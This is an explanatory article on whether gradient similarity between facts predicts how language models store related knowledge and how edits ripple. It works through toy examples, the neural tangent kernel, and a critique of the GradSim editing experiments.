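# Do gradient similarities reveal how language models store related facts?

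## What would it mean for two facts to be stored together?

Gradient similarity measures how alike two examples are in the changes they would make to a neural network during training. Researchers have applied it to facts in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take two facts that a model can state, calculate how the model's internal numbers would have to change to make each one more likely, and compare the two lists of changes. When the lists point in the same direction, some researchers conclude that the model stores both facts in the same place. "Place" is a loose word in a network of billions of numbers, and whether the conclusion holds depends a good deal on what it means.

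### Facts and prompts

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). To test whether a model knows a fact, researchers turn the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence, the prompt, and check whether the model supplies the object. For example, the model should complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) define a model as knowing a fact if it can fill the gap in a sentence that expresses it. They also noted that, for some relations, the same model answered better or worse depending on the sentence template. A failed prompt therefore does not prove that the fact is missing, so they treat their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows.

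### Weights, loss and gradients

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers it uses to turn a prompt into an answer. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on one example, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the expected answer. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Training nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

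A model with two weights, w₁ = 7 and w₂ = 1, is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it gives the right answer a score of 3w₁ + 4w₂ for fact A, 8w₁ + 6w₂ for fact B and 4w₁ − 3w₂ for fact C. For simplicity, the loss is minus the score, so its gradients are (−3, −4) for A, (−8, −6) for B and (−4, 3) for C.

The gradient dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For A and B it is 24 + 24 = 48. A gradient's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 5 for A and 10 for B. The gradient cosine divides the dot product by both lengths, which gives 48 / (5 × 10) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point in the same direction, −1 that they point in opposite directions, and 0 that they are at right angles. If B's gradient were ten times as long, its dot product with A would rise to 480, but the cosine would stay at 0.96. For A and C, the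 dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is also 0, even though both scores depend on both weights.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in detail. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors.

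Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many papers call a "feed-forward" block. Attention moves information between tokens, so at the last word of "Paris is the capital of" the model can use what it computed at "Paris". The MLP block processes each token separately. One weight matrix multiplies the token's vector, a simple nonlinear function turns the result into values called neuron activations, and another weight matrix turns those into an output vector.

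Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write the vector h after layer l as h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), where a comes from attention and m from the MLP. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers read from it and write to it. After the last layer, the output layer converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

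### Knowledge editing and ripple effects

Knowledge editing means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for one fact. ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues, rewrites a single MLP matrix so that, for example, the model says the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. A ripple effect is a change in the model's answers about other facts after such an edit.

Some ripple effects of editing a model's knowledge are desirable. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* for changes that an edit logically requires. For example, if a model is edited to make Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, it should also identify him as the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, use the term for any unintended change to related knowledge, whether or not the facts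 are logically connected.

### Three senses of shared storage

GradSim, the measure at the centre of the debate, is the cosine similarity between the gradients for an edited fact and a related one. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed it, starting from the intuition that "knowledge represented by similar parameters will respond similarly to parameter updates". This combines two separate ideas, that facts are represented by similar parameters and that they respond similarly to updates. Other work adds a third.

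- Shared weights: the model needs the same weights to answer both facts. The test is to remove those weights, usually by setting them or their outputs to zero, and see whether both answers go.
- Coupled change: changing one fact changes the other. The test is to edit one, or train on it, and measure the other.
- Shared representation: the two prompts evoke similar internal vectors. The test is to run both prompts and compare the vectors at some layer.

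In the two-weight model, two facts can need the same weight even when an edit that erases one leaves the other unchanged. If the model answers correctly whenever the score passes 10, it gets facts A and C right, because both score 25. Setting w₁ to zero lowers A's score to 4 and C's to −3, so both facts need that weight. Adding A's gradient to the weights raises A's loss and changes the weights from (7, 1) to (4, −3). A's score falls to 0, but C's stays at 25. The multipliers (3, 4) and (4, −3), which stand in for internal vectors here, are also at right angles.

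Shared representation can also occur on its own. Suppose a fact D has a prompt that produces the same vector as A, (3, 4), but an answer with its own pair of weights. Changing w₁ and w₂ then cannot affect D. Real transformers have a similar arrangement, since the output layer keeps separate weights for each token in the vocabulary. Coupled change can occur without shared weights if a weight is currently zero and receives input from both prompts. Neither fact depends on this weight, because removing it changes nothing, but an edit that sets it to a large value will change both scores.

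*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified, for each of twelve relations, the 3,000 neurons in Llama-2 models whose activity best distinguished prompts with that relation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the relations "mother" and "father" shared 2,053 of these neurons, though their prompts also shared many subjects. Switching off one relation's neurons did not reliably cause large drops in accuracy on relations that shared many of them, and it sometimes improved accuracy on another relation. Switching off the neurons for a person's sport hurt answers about that person's playing position, but the reverse did not hold. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it cannot represent this kind of one-way dependence.

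Even a single fact may not have one set of weights. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched four models for small groups of neurons and attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) that a model needs for one fact in one question format. For the official languages of countries, in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, switching off such a group cut accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. An open question and a multiple-choice question about the same country seem to rely on different components. However, the search favored groups that could be switched off with little effect on anything else, so it is good at finding what separates two formats and could easily miss weights that both use. Still, a description of the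 weights for a fact is incomplete unless it includes how the question was asked.

Coupled change is also different from shared representation. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made models unlearn private details such as email addresses, then compared the forgetting with several measures of association between records. Forgetting had a correlation of 0.73 with the gradient dot product, but only 0.36 with the similarity of internal vectors. It had almost no correlation (−0.04) with links between senders and recipients in the email archive. For edits to ordinary facts, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) report the opposite ranking in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, with internal vectors ahead of gradients. A high value for gradient similarity or vector similarity is therefore poor grounds for assuming a high value for the other.

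### Kinds of related pair

How two facts are related matters as much as the measure. The table pairs the prompt "Paris is the capital of", with the answer "France", with eight other prompts. The last column shows what a consistent model would do after an edit that makes Paris the capital of Italy.

| Kind of pair | Other prompt and its answer | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The city of Paris serves as the capital of": France | becomes Italy |
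| Translation | "Paris est la capitale de": la France | becomes l'Italie |
| Reversal | "The capital of France is": Paris | no longer Paris |
| Negation | "Paris is not the capital of": any country but France | may be France, not Italy |
| Same subject | "The river that runs through Paris is the": Seine | stays |
| Same relation | "Tokyo is the capital of": Japan | stays |
| Same answer | "Camembert cheese comes from": France | stays |
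| Logical consequence | "The official language of the country whose capital is Paris is": French | becomes Italian |

The kinds overlap. A paraphrase has the same subject, relation and answer as the original, so a high similarity between the two could come from the answer word alone. Measuring the similarity of pairs that share only the answer helps check for this.

Reversal is on the list because models are bad at it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences about invented celebrities. One example, reproduced in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), is that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Models that learn such a sentence fail to generalize from the description back to the name, though to a person the two directions are one fact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and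 colleagues (2024) report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. Negation pairs are the opposite case, because their wording is nearly identical but their answers are incompatible. Researchers can make them in bulk by adding "not" to existing templates, as in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019).

The usual benchmark for logical consequences is RippleEdits (Cohen et al.), which has about 5,000 edits and six tests. Two tests chain the edited fact to a neighbouring one, as in the last row of the table. A third applies logical rules (if X is a sibling of Y, then Y is a sibling of X), and a fourth refers to the subject by an alias. The last two check that the edit has not changed the other correct objects of the same relation, such as a person's other siblings, or unrelated facts about the subject.

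Editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent on these tests with 2023 models, but individual scores varied widely. Edited models correctly answered questions that used an alias at least 86.8 percent of the time in every setting. On the logical rules, ROME with the model GPT-J scored 53.8 percent for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same benchmark and reports scores of 0.33 and 0.50 on the logical rules for two models of a newer type, although these scores are based on only nine and eight edits.

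### Why the question matters

Anyone who changes a model after training would like to know beforehand what else will change. Before an edit, a reliable measure of shared storage would show which other facts to protect or retest.

Unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model, has the same problem on a larger scale. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight methods for unlearning biological hazards on a Llama 3 model. Accuracy fell most on topics close to the target and generally recovered with distance, in a different pattern for each method. How connected a fact is may also affect whether it survives. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), the facts with the strongest connections to other facts were the easiest for models to recall before unlearning. After a method that runs training in reverse on the unwanted facts, they were the least likely to survive, in all eight combinations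 of model and subject area. The proposed explanation is that well-connected facts share weights with many others, so unlearning those others damages them too. But the shared weights are inferred from facts changing together, and the toy model is a reason to want separate evidence for them.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new material, raises a subtler difficulty about what counts as a change. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on new facts one after another until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. When the training used repeated statements, these lost facts still kept about 69 percent of the log-probability they had gained from their original training. When asked about a lost fact, the model mostly gave the newest fact instead. Someone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that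 the new facts had overwritten the old ones, and would have missed that most of the old learning was still detectable in the probabilities.

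## What does the similarity of two gradients measure?

The dot product of two facts' gradients measures how a very small training step on one fact affects the other. Whether it is also evidence that the facts share weights or a representation depends on how gradients arise inside a network.

### The effect of one small step

Write θ for the weights, L₁ and L₂ for the losses on two facts, and g₁ and g₂ for their gradients. A step of plain gradient descent on the first fact, with step size η, changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg₁. If the step is small, each weight alters L₂ by its own change times the rate at which L₂ responds to it. Adding this up over all the weights gives

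L₂(θ − ηg₁) ≈ L₂(θ) − η(g₁ · g₂)

The loss on the second fact therefore falls by about η times the gradient dot product. If the dot product is negative, training on the first fact raises the loss on the second.

In the two-weight model, the gradients were (−3, −4) for fact A, (−8, −6) for B and (−4, 3) for C. A step on A with η = 0.01 adds 0.03 to w₁ and 0.04 to w₂. B's score rises by 8 × 0.03 + 6 × 0.04 = 0.48, which is η times 48, the dot product of A's and B's gradients. C's score changes by 4 × 0.03 − 3 × 0.04 = 0. The score changes equal η times the dot products exactly only because the scores in this model are linear in the weights.

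Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, arrived at the same calculation while working with satellite images. They had trained a network to align building maps with photographs, and its results were much more accurate than the misaligned maps it was trained on. The network had probably averaged out the errors across similar images, so they needed a definition of "similar" based on the network rather than on human vision. They defined similarity as how much the output for one image changes when training changes the output for another by one unit. This equals the dot product of the two gradients divided by the squared length of the gradient on the trained example.

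For A and B, the answer depends on which fact the training uses. Each unit gained on A brings 48/25 = 1.92 units on B, while each unit gained on B brings only 48/100 = 0.48 on A. The gradient cosine, 0.96, is the geometric mean of these two effects (the square root of 1.92 × 0.48), even though one is four times the other. Someone who edits A and wants to predict the effect on B needs the 1.92, which can't be calculated from the cosine alone.

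The effect of a training step also depends on the optimizer. Language models usually train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) approximate the early stage of fine-tuning with Adam by a rule that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. The effect on another fact then depends on the dot product of that fact's gradient with the signs of the trained fact's gradient. The gradients of A and C have a cosine of exactly 0, but under this rule training on either fact changes the other's score. A step on A adds η to both weights, which raises C's score by 4η − 3η = η. A step on C adds η to w₁ and subtracts it from w₂, which lowers A's score by η.

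### Probability or log-probability

Qin and colleagues define GradSim with gradients of the answer's probability P, whereas training normally uses its logarithm. The choice doesn't affect the cosine, because the gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P, and dividing a vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. Using the loss, −log P, reverses both gradients, so the minus signs cancel in the cosine.

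Unlike the cosine, the dot product changes between probabilities and log-probabilities. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.5, the dot product of the probability gradients is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 times that of the log-probability gradients. Using the raw score that a token receives before the softmax function changes the cosine too. A model can raise the score of "Paris" without changing any other token's score, but it can raise the probability of "Paris" only by making other answers less likely. Two papers that both report "gradient similarity" may therefore disagree because one uses scores and the other uses probabilities.

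### Input activations and error signals

For each token, a weight matrix multiplies an input activation *a* to produce an output vector. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, works back from the loss through the layers. At each matrix it computes an error signal *δ*, which lists how fast the loss changes with each entry of the matrix's output.

The weight in row i and column j multiplies the j-th entry of the input a, and the result is added to the i-th entry of the output. The weight's gradient is therefore δᵢaⱼ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Together, these products form the outer product of δ and a. A transformer applies the same matrix to every token, so the matrix's gradient is the sum of these outer products, one per token.

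The dot product of two outer products separates into two factors:

Σᵢⱼ (δᵢaⱼ)(δ′ᵢa′ⱼ) = (δ · δ′)(a · a′)

For two prompts with several tokens each, every token s of the first pairs with every token t of the second:

g₁ · g₂ = Σₛ Σₜ (a₁(s) · a₂(t)) × (δ₁(s) · δ₂(t))

Each term in the dot product of two gradients is an input similarity times an error-signal similarity. The dot product for a whole model is the sum of these terms over all its matrices. When only one token on each side contributes, the gradient cosine for a matrix is the input cosine times the error cosine.

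The two factors carry different information. *Backward Lens* (2024) translated both into words by passing them through the output layer of GPT-2 XL. In one example, an edit changes the developer of the iPod Nano from Apple to BMW. At the first matrix of each MLP block, the input activations reflected the prediction the model was building layer by layer, while the error signals reflected what the update would insert. An MLP gradient therefore combines what the model has computed from the prompt so far with what the new answer requires.

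A weight's current value affects its own gradient only through the error signal, so the weight with the largest gradient may not be the one the answer most depends on. This is a problem for the idea that gradients map where a fact is stored, which Qin and colleagues justify by noting that gradients show which parameters are responsible for making an answer more or less likely. In the two-weight model, fact A's score is 3w₁ + 4w₂, with w₁ = 7 and w₂ = 1. The gradient is larger for w₂, because a small change there has more effect. But removing w₁ lowers the score by 21 points, while removing w₂ lowers it by only 4.

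To support their reading, Qin and colleagues also compared three wordings of the statement that the currency DiCaprio uses is the Syrian pound. For each wording, they summed the absolute values of the gradient entries in each of 32 MLP matrices of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the three wordings gave very similar profiles across the layers. This is weak evidence that the wordings involve the same weights, because two gradients can have the same total in every layer even if their nonzero entries fall on entirely different weights.

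Answers longer than one token add more terms. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) handles these answers with teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token given the correct earlier ones. For long texts, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* that the dot product of two output-layer gradients is approximately the dot product of the average error signals times the dot product of the average inputs. The approximation gets worse as the error signals vary more from token to token.

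A related gradient score has been used to reward a model for solving mathematics problems the way an expert does. On six problems with several identifiable methods, correct solutions scored 0.45 on average when they used the expert's method and 0.13 when they used another. Gradients can evidently reflect more than the final answer, though solutions that use the same method also tend to share many expressions.

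### Paris and Rome at the output layer

The two factors are easiest to see in the output layer, where the error signal is simply the predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct answer and 0 for everything else. Suppose a model has only three possible answers, "Paris", "Rome" and "other", and consider four new facts.

- Fact A, "The capital of France is". The model gives Paris 0.7, Rome 0.2 and other 0.1. Paris is correct, so the error signal is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).
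- Fact B, "Marie Curie did her research in". The probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Paris is again correct. The error signal is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2).
- Fact C, "The capital of Italy is". The probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and Rome is correct. The error signal is (0.3, −0.5, 0.2).
- Fact D, "The capital of Spain is". The probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and "other" is correct. The error signal is (0.1, 0.4, −0.5).

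For A and B, the dot product of the error signals is 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.23. Their lengths are 0.374 and 0.616, so the error cosine is 0.997. For A and C, the dot product is −0.09 − 0.10 + 0.02 = −0.17 and the cosine is −0.74. For A and D, the dot product is −0.03 + 0.08 − 0.05 = 0, so the cosine is also 0. Suppose also that the input activations for the three questions about capitals have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and that those for the Curie prompt have a cosine of only 0.1 with A's.

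| Pair | Input cosine | Error cosine | Gradient cosine | Small training step on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same answer) | 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.10 | helps B slightly |
| A and C (same relation) | 0.9 | −0.74 | −0.66 | harms C |
| A and D (same relation) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | leaves D unchanged |

A and C have the lowest gradient cosine in the table, yet their inputs are nearly the same. Training on A changes the rows and columns of the output matrix that C depends on, in a way that favors Paris over Rome. The strongly negative cosine therefore indicates heavy overlap with competing answers. Reading the cosine as a scale from "separate" to "shared" would wrongly class this pair as separate.

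The zero for A and D comes from cancellation. Training on A lowers the score of Rome, which reduces the loss on D, but it also raises the score of Paris and lowers the score of "other", which both increase that loss. The reduction (0.08) equals the combined increase (0.03 + 0.05), so the loss on D stays the same even though both facts involve every row of the matrix. As in the two-weight model, a zero cosine does not mean that the two facts use separate weights.

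When two facts have the same one-token answer, their error signals have matching signs in every position, because the error signal is negative only at the correct answer. The dot product of these error signals can therefore never be negative, whatever the facts are about. For A and B, the low input cosine keeps this effect small. If both prompts had produced similar activations, perhaps because of similar wording, the gradient cosine would have been close to 1 without any shared fact. If the gradients had come from raw scores, the error signals for A and C would have been (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their cosine would have been 0 instead of −0.74.

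Backpropagation computes the error signals of earlier layers from the same list of errors, multiplying it by the output matrix and passing the result down through each block. A shared answer can therefore make gradients similar well below the output layer, although the exact path depends on the prompt.

In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) compared the gradients of 410 facts with those of their negations, such as "The capital of France is not", scored with the same answer word. Across the last transformer block and the output layer, the average gradient cosine was 0.85 for Qwen3-4B, 0.86 for Qwen3-30B and 0.62 for OLMo-3-7B. The cosine would be −1 if a small update that made a statement more likely always made its negation less likely by the same amount. In the output layer, the error factor can't be negative because the answer is the same, so the cosine could be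 −1 only if the word "not" reversed the direction of the input activation. Much of the high similarity could come from the near-identical wording and the repeated answer.

Qin and colleagues also found high GradSim for negated facts, and concluded that a fact and its negation are "entangled in similar knowledge storage locations". A failure they call over-ripple raises a similar question. After an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's nationality to Syrian, models tend to answer "Syria" even when asked which language he speaks. The language question had a much higher GradSim with the edited fact when paired with "Syria" than with the correct answer, "Arabic". Since "Syria" is also the edited fact's new answer, the repeated token could explain at least part of the difference.

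Chang and colleagues also worked out what gradients would have to look like for every small update to keep a model's facts consistent. A fact and its negation would need opposite gradients, a fact and its reversal would need identical ones, and unrelated facts would have to be possible to adjust independently. So in a perfectly consistent model, a fact and its negation would have a cosine of −1, the lowest possible, despite being closely related logically. The output layer cannot meet the requirement for reversals, because "France" and "Paris" have different rows there and their error signals cannot point the same way. For chains of facts, they proved that no useful arrangement of gradients can guarantee consistency under every small update, although an update in a carefully chosen direction might still keep the facts consistent.

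### Overlap and alignment

Two facts can involve the same weights (overlap) without pushing them in the same direction (alignment). *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (Weber, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately, using rules of English grammar instead of facts. For each rule, the researchers took pairs of sentences such as "John did not see anything" and the ungrammatical "John did see anything", and subtracted one gradient from the other to isolate the rule. They kept only the weights where the difference exceeded 0.001, which on average were 5 percent of all weights and accounted for 81 percent of the total gradient size.

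Overlap was the number of weights two rules shared, divided by the number that either used. Alignment was the cosine between their gradients. Weber and colleagues expected rules with high overlap and aligned gradients to help each other, rules with high overlap and conflicting gradients to interfere, and rules with little overlap to have no effect on each other. They then trained models on one rule at a time and tested them on the others.

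In the largest model, with 203 million weights, overlap had a correlation of 0.39 with how much training on one rule changed accuracy on another. The correlation was 0.69 for alignment and 0.46 for the product of the two measures. Weber and colleagues conclude that sharing parameters is "necessary but not sufficient" for one rule to benefit from training on another.

Irregular word forms are an extreme example of interference. A form such as "hidden" is correct as an adjective but wrong as a simple past tense, and the models did not learn to distinguish the two uses. In the largest model, training on one use reduced accuracy on the other, with an average transfer score of −0.97, where −1 is the lowest possible score.

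These were small models tested on grammatical rules, so the exact correlations may not carry over to facts in larger models. But they fit the first-order result well. The cosine predicted coupled change well because it includes direction, which also makes it a poor count of shared weights. Even the overlap score counts weights with large gradients, and these may not be the weights an answer depends on, as in the two-weight model.

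### The neural tangent kernel

The theory of the neural tangent kernel underlies gradient similarity. A kernel is a function that measures how alike two inputs are. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) studies the kernel that results from representing each input by the gradient of the network's output. For a network with one output, this kernel is the dot product of the two inputs' gradients. The paper proves that the kernel governs how the network's outputs change during gradient descent.

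A language model has one output score for every token in its vocabulary, so for each pair of prompts the kernel is a matrix K. Each entry describes how a push on one token's score for the first prompt would move some token's score for the second. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula by Ren and Sutherland that connects K to probabilities. For a single answer token, it reduces to

change in log P₂ ≈ η δ₂ᵀKδ₁

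where P₂ is the probability of the correct answer to the second prompt, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the error signals at the output. The right-hand side is η times the gradient dot product from the first derivation, now separated into a part that belongs to the network's sensitivity to its weights (K) and a part that belongs to the model's current mistakes (δ₁ and δ₂).

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) further divides K into a part from the output layer and a part from all earlier weights. The output layer's part is the dot product of the two prompts' final internal vectors, multiplied by the identity matrix. Because of the identity matrix, a push on the score of "Paris" for one prompt changes only the score of "Paris" for the other through this layer alone. Substituting the output layer's part into the formula gives exactly the product of input similarity and error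 similarity in the Paris and Rome example.

Separating K from the errors shows that GradSim can change when the similarity of the inputs does not. Suppose the model learns that Paris is not the capital of Italy, and its probabilities for fact C become 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The error signal becomes (0, −0.5, 0.5), and its cosine with fact A's error signal rises from −0.74 to −0.19. With the input cosine still at 0.9, the gradient cosine rises from −0.66 to −0.17. The two facts look much less opposed, although only the model's probabilities for the wrong answers to fact C have changed.

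Charpiat and colleagues raise a related objection to similarity measures based on the loss, such as influence functions. These measures depend on the training objective as well as the network, and with noisy labels they may reflect random errors that the network could not fit, so Charpiat and colleagues compare gradients of the output itself. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, also separate similarity from the effect of the loss in several methods that estimate the influence of training examples. Each score is a similarity term multiplied by terms for how strongly the loss responds to the model's outputs, so a pair can score high because the two examples are similar or because the model is doing badly on them.

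Charpiat and colleagues prove that in a network that uses each weight only once, two inputs with identical gradients must also have identical internal activations, at least for all activations that can affect the output. In such a network, a perfect gradient match would be evidence of shared representation. But the theorem fails for networks that reuse weights in several positions, as transformers do for every token. Each weight's gradient is then a sum over positions, and different combinations of activations and error signals can have the same sum.

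### How far the linear approximation reaches

Everything so far assumes a small step. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) sets out the standard expansion of the loss after a larger one. Applied to two facts, it reads

L₂(θ − ηg₁) = L₂(θ) − η(g₁ · g₂) + ½η²(g₁ᵀH₂g₁) + …

where H₂ describes the curvature of the second fact's loss. Doubling the step doubles the first-order term but quadruples the curvature term. If the gradient dot product is zero, the curvature term is the largest one left. The linear approximation is therefore least reliable for exactly those pairs that a cosine near zero would label as independent.

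Chang and colleagues tested the approximation on 100 facts in Qwen3-4B. They changed the weights of layer 10 along each fact's own gradient and compared the real change in the answer's score with the predicted one. Up to a step length of 0.001, the real change was 97 to 100 percent of the prediction. At 0.01 it was 89 percent, and the predictions still accounted for 98 percent of the variation between facts. At 0.1, these figures fell to 21 and 19 percent. The test measured only how a step affects the fact being trained, so it doesn't show how large a step can be before the predictions fail for a second fact.

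A single step of ordinary training is usually small enough for a first-order approximation to predict the change in loss well. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) measured how the loss on individual tokens changed along a model's next weight update. Once the rapid early fall in loss had slowed, the correlation between the actual changes and the first-order predictions was close to 1.

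Gradients change over many training steps. Jacot and colleagues proved that the neural tangent kernel stays constant only in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In any real network it varies during training, so a gradient cosine describes one moment. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how long such a description stays useful. They trained a model with 150 million weights, paused at regular intervals, and continued from each pause with a linear approximation. They checked how long the approximation's decrease in loss stayed within 10 percent of the real model's.

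The approximation held for at most 0.3 percent of the total training budget when it started a tenth of the way through training, and for the full 10 percent tested when it started nine tenths of the way through. Gradients from a fully trained model are thus more likely to describe its behavior than gradients from early in training. Still, the approximation can closely match the loss averaged over many texts while its predictions for individual facts are inaccurate.

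Fine-tuning gives mixed results. Malladi and colleagues examined 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per category. They required a linear approximation to recover at least half of the improvement from real fine-tuning, and the kernel to stay roughly constant. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions. Question classification, where the prompt was just a colon, was one of those that failed. The researchers argue that a model needs only small adjustments when the prompt makes the new task resemble its original training.

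Keeping the weights close to their starting point can also help. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and, for a squared-error loss, proves a limit on how far the result can differ from the linear approximation. But too strong a penalty can prevent the model from learning the new task. A similar problem arises in knowledge editing, because replacing one confident answer with another may require a larger change than the linear approximation can describe.

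## Does gradient similarity predict which facts change together after an edit?

Researchers can test directly whether facts change together by editing one fact and checking whether the facts with the most similar gradients changed too. Qin and colleagues ran this test with GradSim. If their intuition about storage is right, even facts that contradict each other should change together when their gradients are similar, and closely related facts should not when their gradients differ.

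### The GradSim experiment

Let q₁ and a₁ be the prompt and answer for the edited fact, and q₂ and a₂ those for a related fact. Then

GradSim = cos(∇P(a₁ | q₁), ∇P(a₂ | q₂))

where ∇ stands for the gradient over the model's weights. In the DiCaprio example, the original answers are "United States" for citizenship and "English" for language, and the edit should change them to "Syria" and "Arabic".

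The edits came from the RippleEdits benchmark, mainly from its collection of popular subjects, because a model is more likely to know something about them. Qin and colleagues applied ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads a change over several layers, to GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They measured the effect on each related fact in three ways:

- Exact match is the share of 50 sampled answers that contain the correct new answer.
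- Absolute gain is how much the edit raises the log-probability of the correct new answer.
- Relative gain is the absolute gain divided by the edited fact's own gain, which allows for some edits being harder to make than others. If "Syria" gains 8 and "Arabic" gains 2, the relative gain is 0.25.

GradSim correlated strongly and positively with these measures across both models and both editing methods. At the highest Pearson correlation, 0.85, GradSim would account for about 72 percent of the variation in the outcome.

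### Two clusters and a missing correlation

In the plots of these results, the points form two separate clusters. Qin and colleagues think the upper one contains successful edits and the lower one unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high overall correlation even when there is none within either cluster. For example, four facts could have a GradSim of 0.1 or 0.2 and a gain of 0 or 1, in every combination, and four more could have a GradSim of 0.5 or 0.6 and a gain of 4 or 5, again in every combination. The correlation would be zero within each group but 0.94 over all eight facts.

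In such a case, GradSim would still tell the two groups apart, but it would not help rank the facts within a group, which is what someone needs when deciding which facts to retest after a successful edit. The paper's discussion gives no separate correlation for either cluster. Relative gain does not settle whether GradSim can rank facts within a group, because a failed edit has a gain close to zero, and dividing by it gives erratic results.

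Pooling different kinds of question could also produce a correlation between GradSim and success rate. A question that refers to the subject by an alias has almost the same prompt as the edit and the same new answer, so it probably has a high GradSim and a high success rate. Questions that need an extra step of reasoning may score low on both. Qin and colleagues labeled their points by task and report that the pattern holds within individual tasks, which counts against this explanation.

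GradSim also compares the gradients of the old answers, whereas the edit pushes the model toward a new one. These directions can oppose each other at the output layer. Suppose the model gives "United States" a probability of 0.7, "Syria" 0.1 and everything else 0.2. The error signal is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2) if the expected answer is "United States" and (0.7, −0.9, 0.2) if it is "Syria". The prompt is the same in both cases, so the cosine between the gradients at this layer equals the cosine between the errors, which is −0.60. ROME also calculates its final weight change with a formula instead of taking small steps down the gradient. The first-order theory therefore does not guarantee that GradSim will predict the effect of an edit, and the correlation of 0.85 is only an empirical observation.

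In the two RippleEdits tasks whose answers should stay the same, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in log-probability. Qin and colleagues take this as confirmation that GradSim is relevant where knowledge is supposed to change. But there is no distinction in a model's weights between desirable and undesirable changes. If similar gradients meant that two facts depended on the same weights, an edit should also disturb the facts with the most similar gradients, even when those facts are supposed to stay the same. Perhaps it did, and increases in log-probability for some facts hid decreases for others. Even so, this experiment doesn't support using GradSim to predict which facts an edit will damage.

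Qin and colleagues say they found a correlation but did not establish a cause. Their comparison of three wordings of one fact does not establish one either, because they did not consider the direction of the gradients.

### Negations, wrong answers and translations

The same paper examines three kinds of failure, which its abstract links to very low GradSim. However, the values mentioned earlier show that the negation failure occurs with high GradSim. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 both completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gains in likelihood for the original and negated statements rose together almost linearly. A low GradSim would have been a good sign here, because the edit should not have spread to the negated statement.

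Over-ripple, the tendency to answer "Syria" to the language question as well, gives mixed evidence. Qin and colleagues note that this wrong answer has a higher GradSim than "Arabic", and use this to explain why the model did about equally well on both. But if GradSim predicted the size of the change, the model should have done clearly better on "Syria".

Of the three cases, only translation fits the abstract well. Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a bilingual model, in either Chinese or English and then asked it about the edited fact in the other language. The model performed poorly, and most GradSim values were close to zero.

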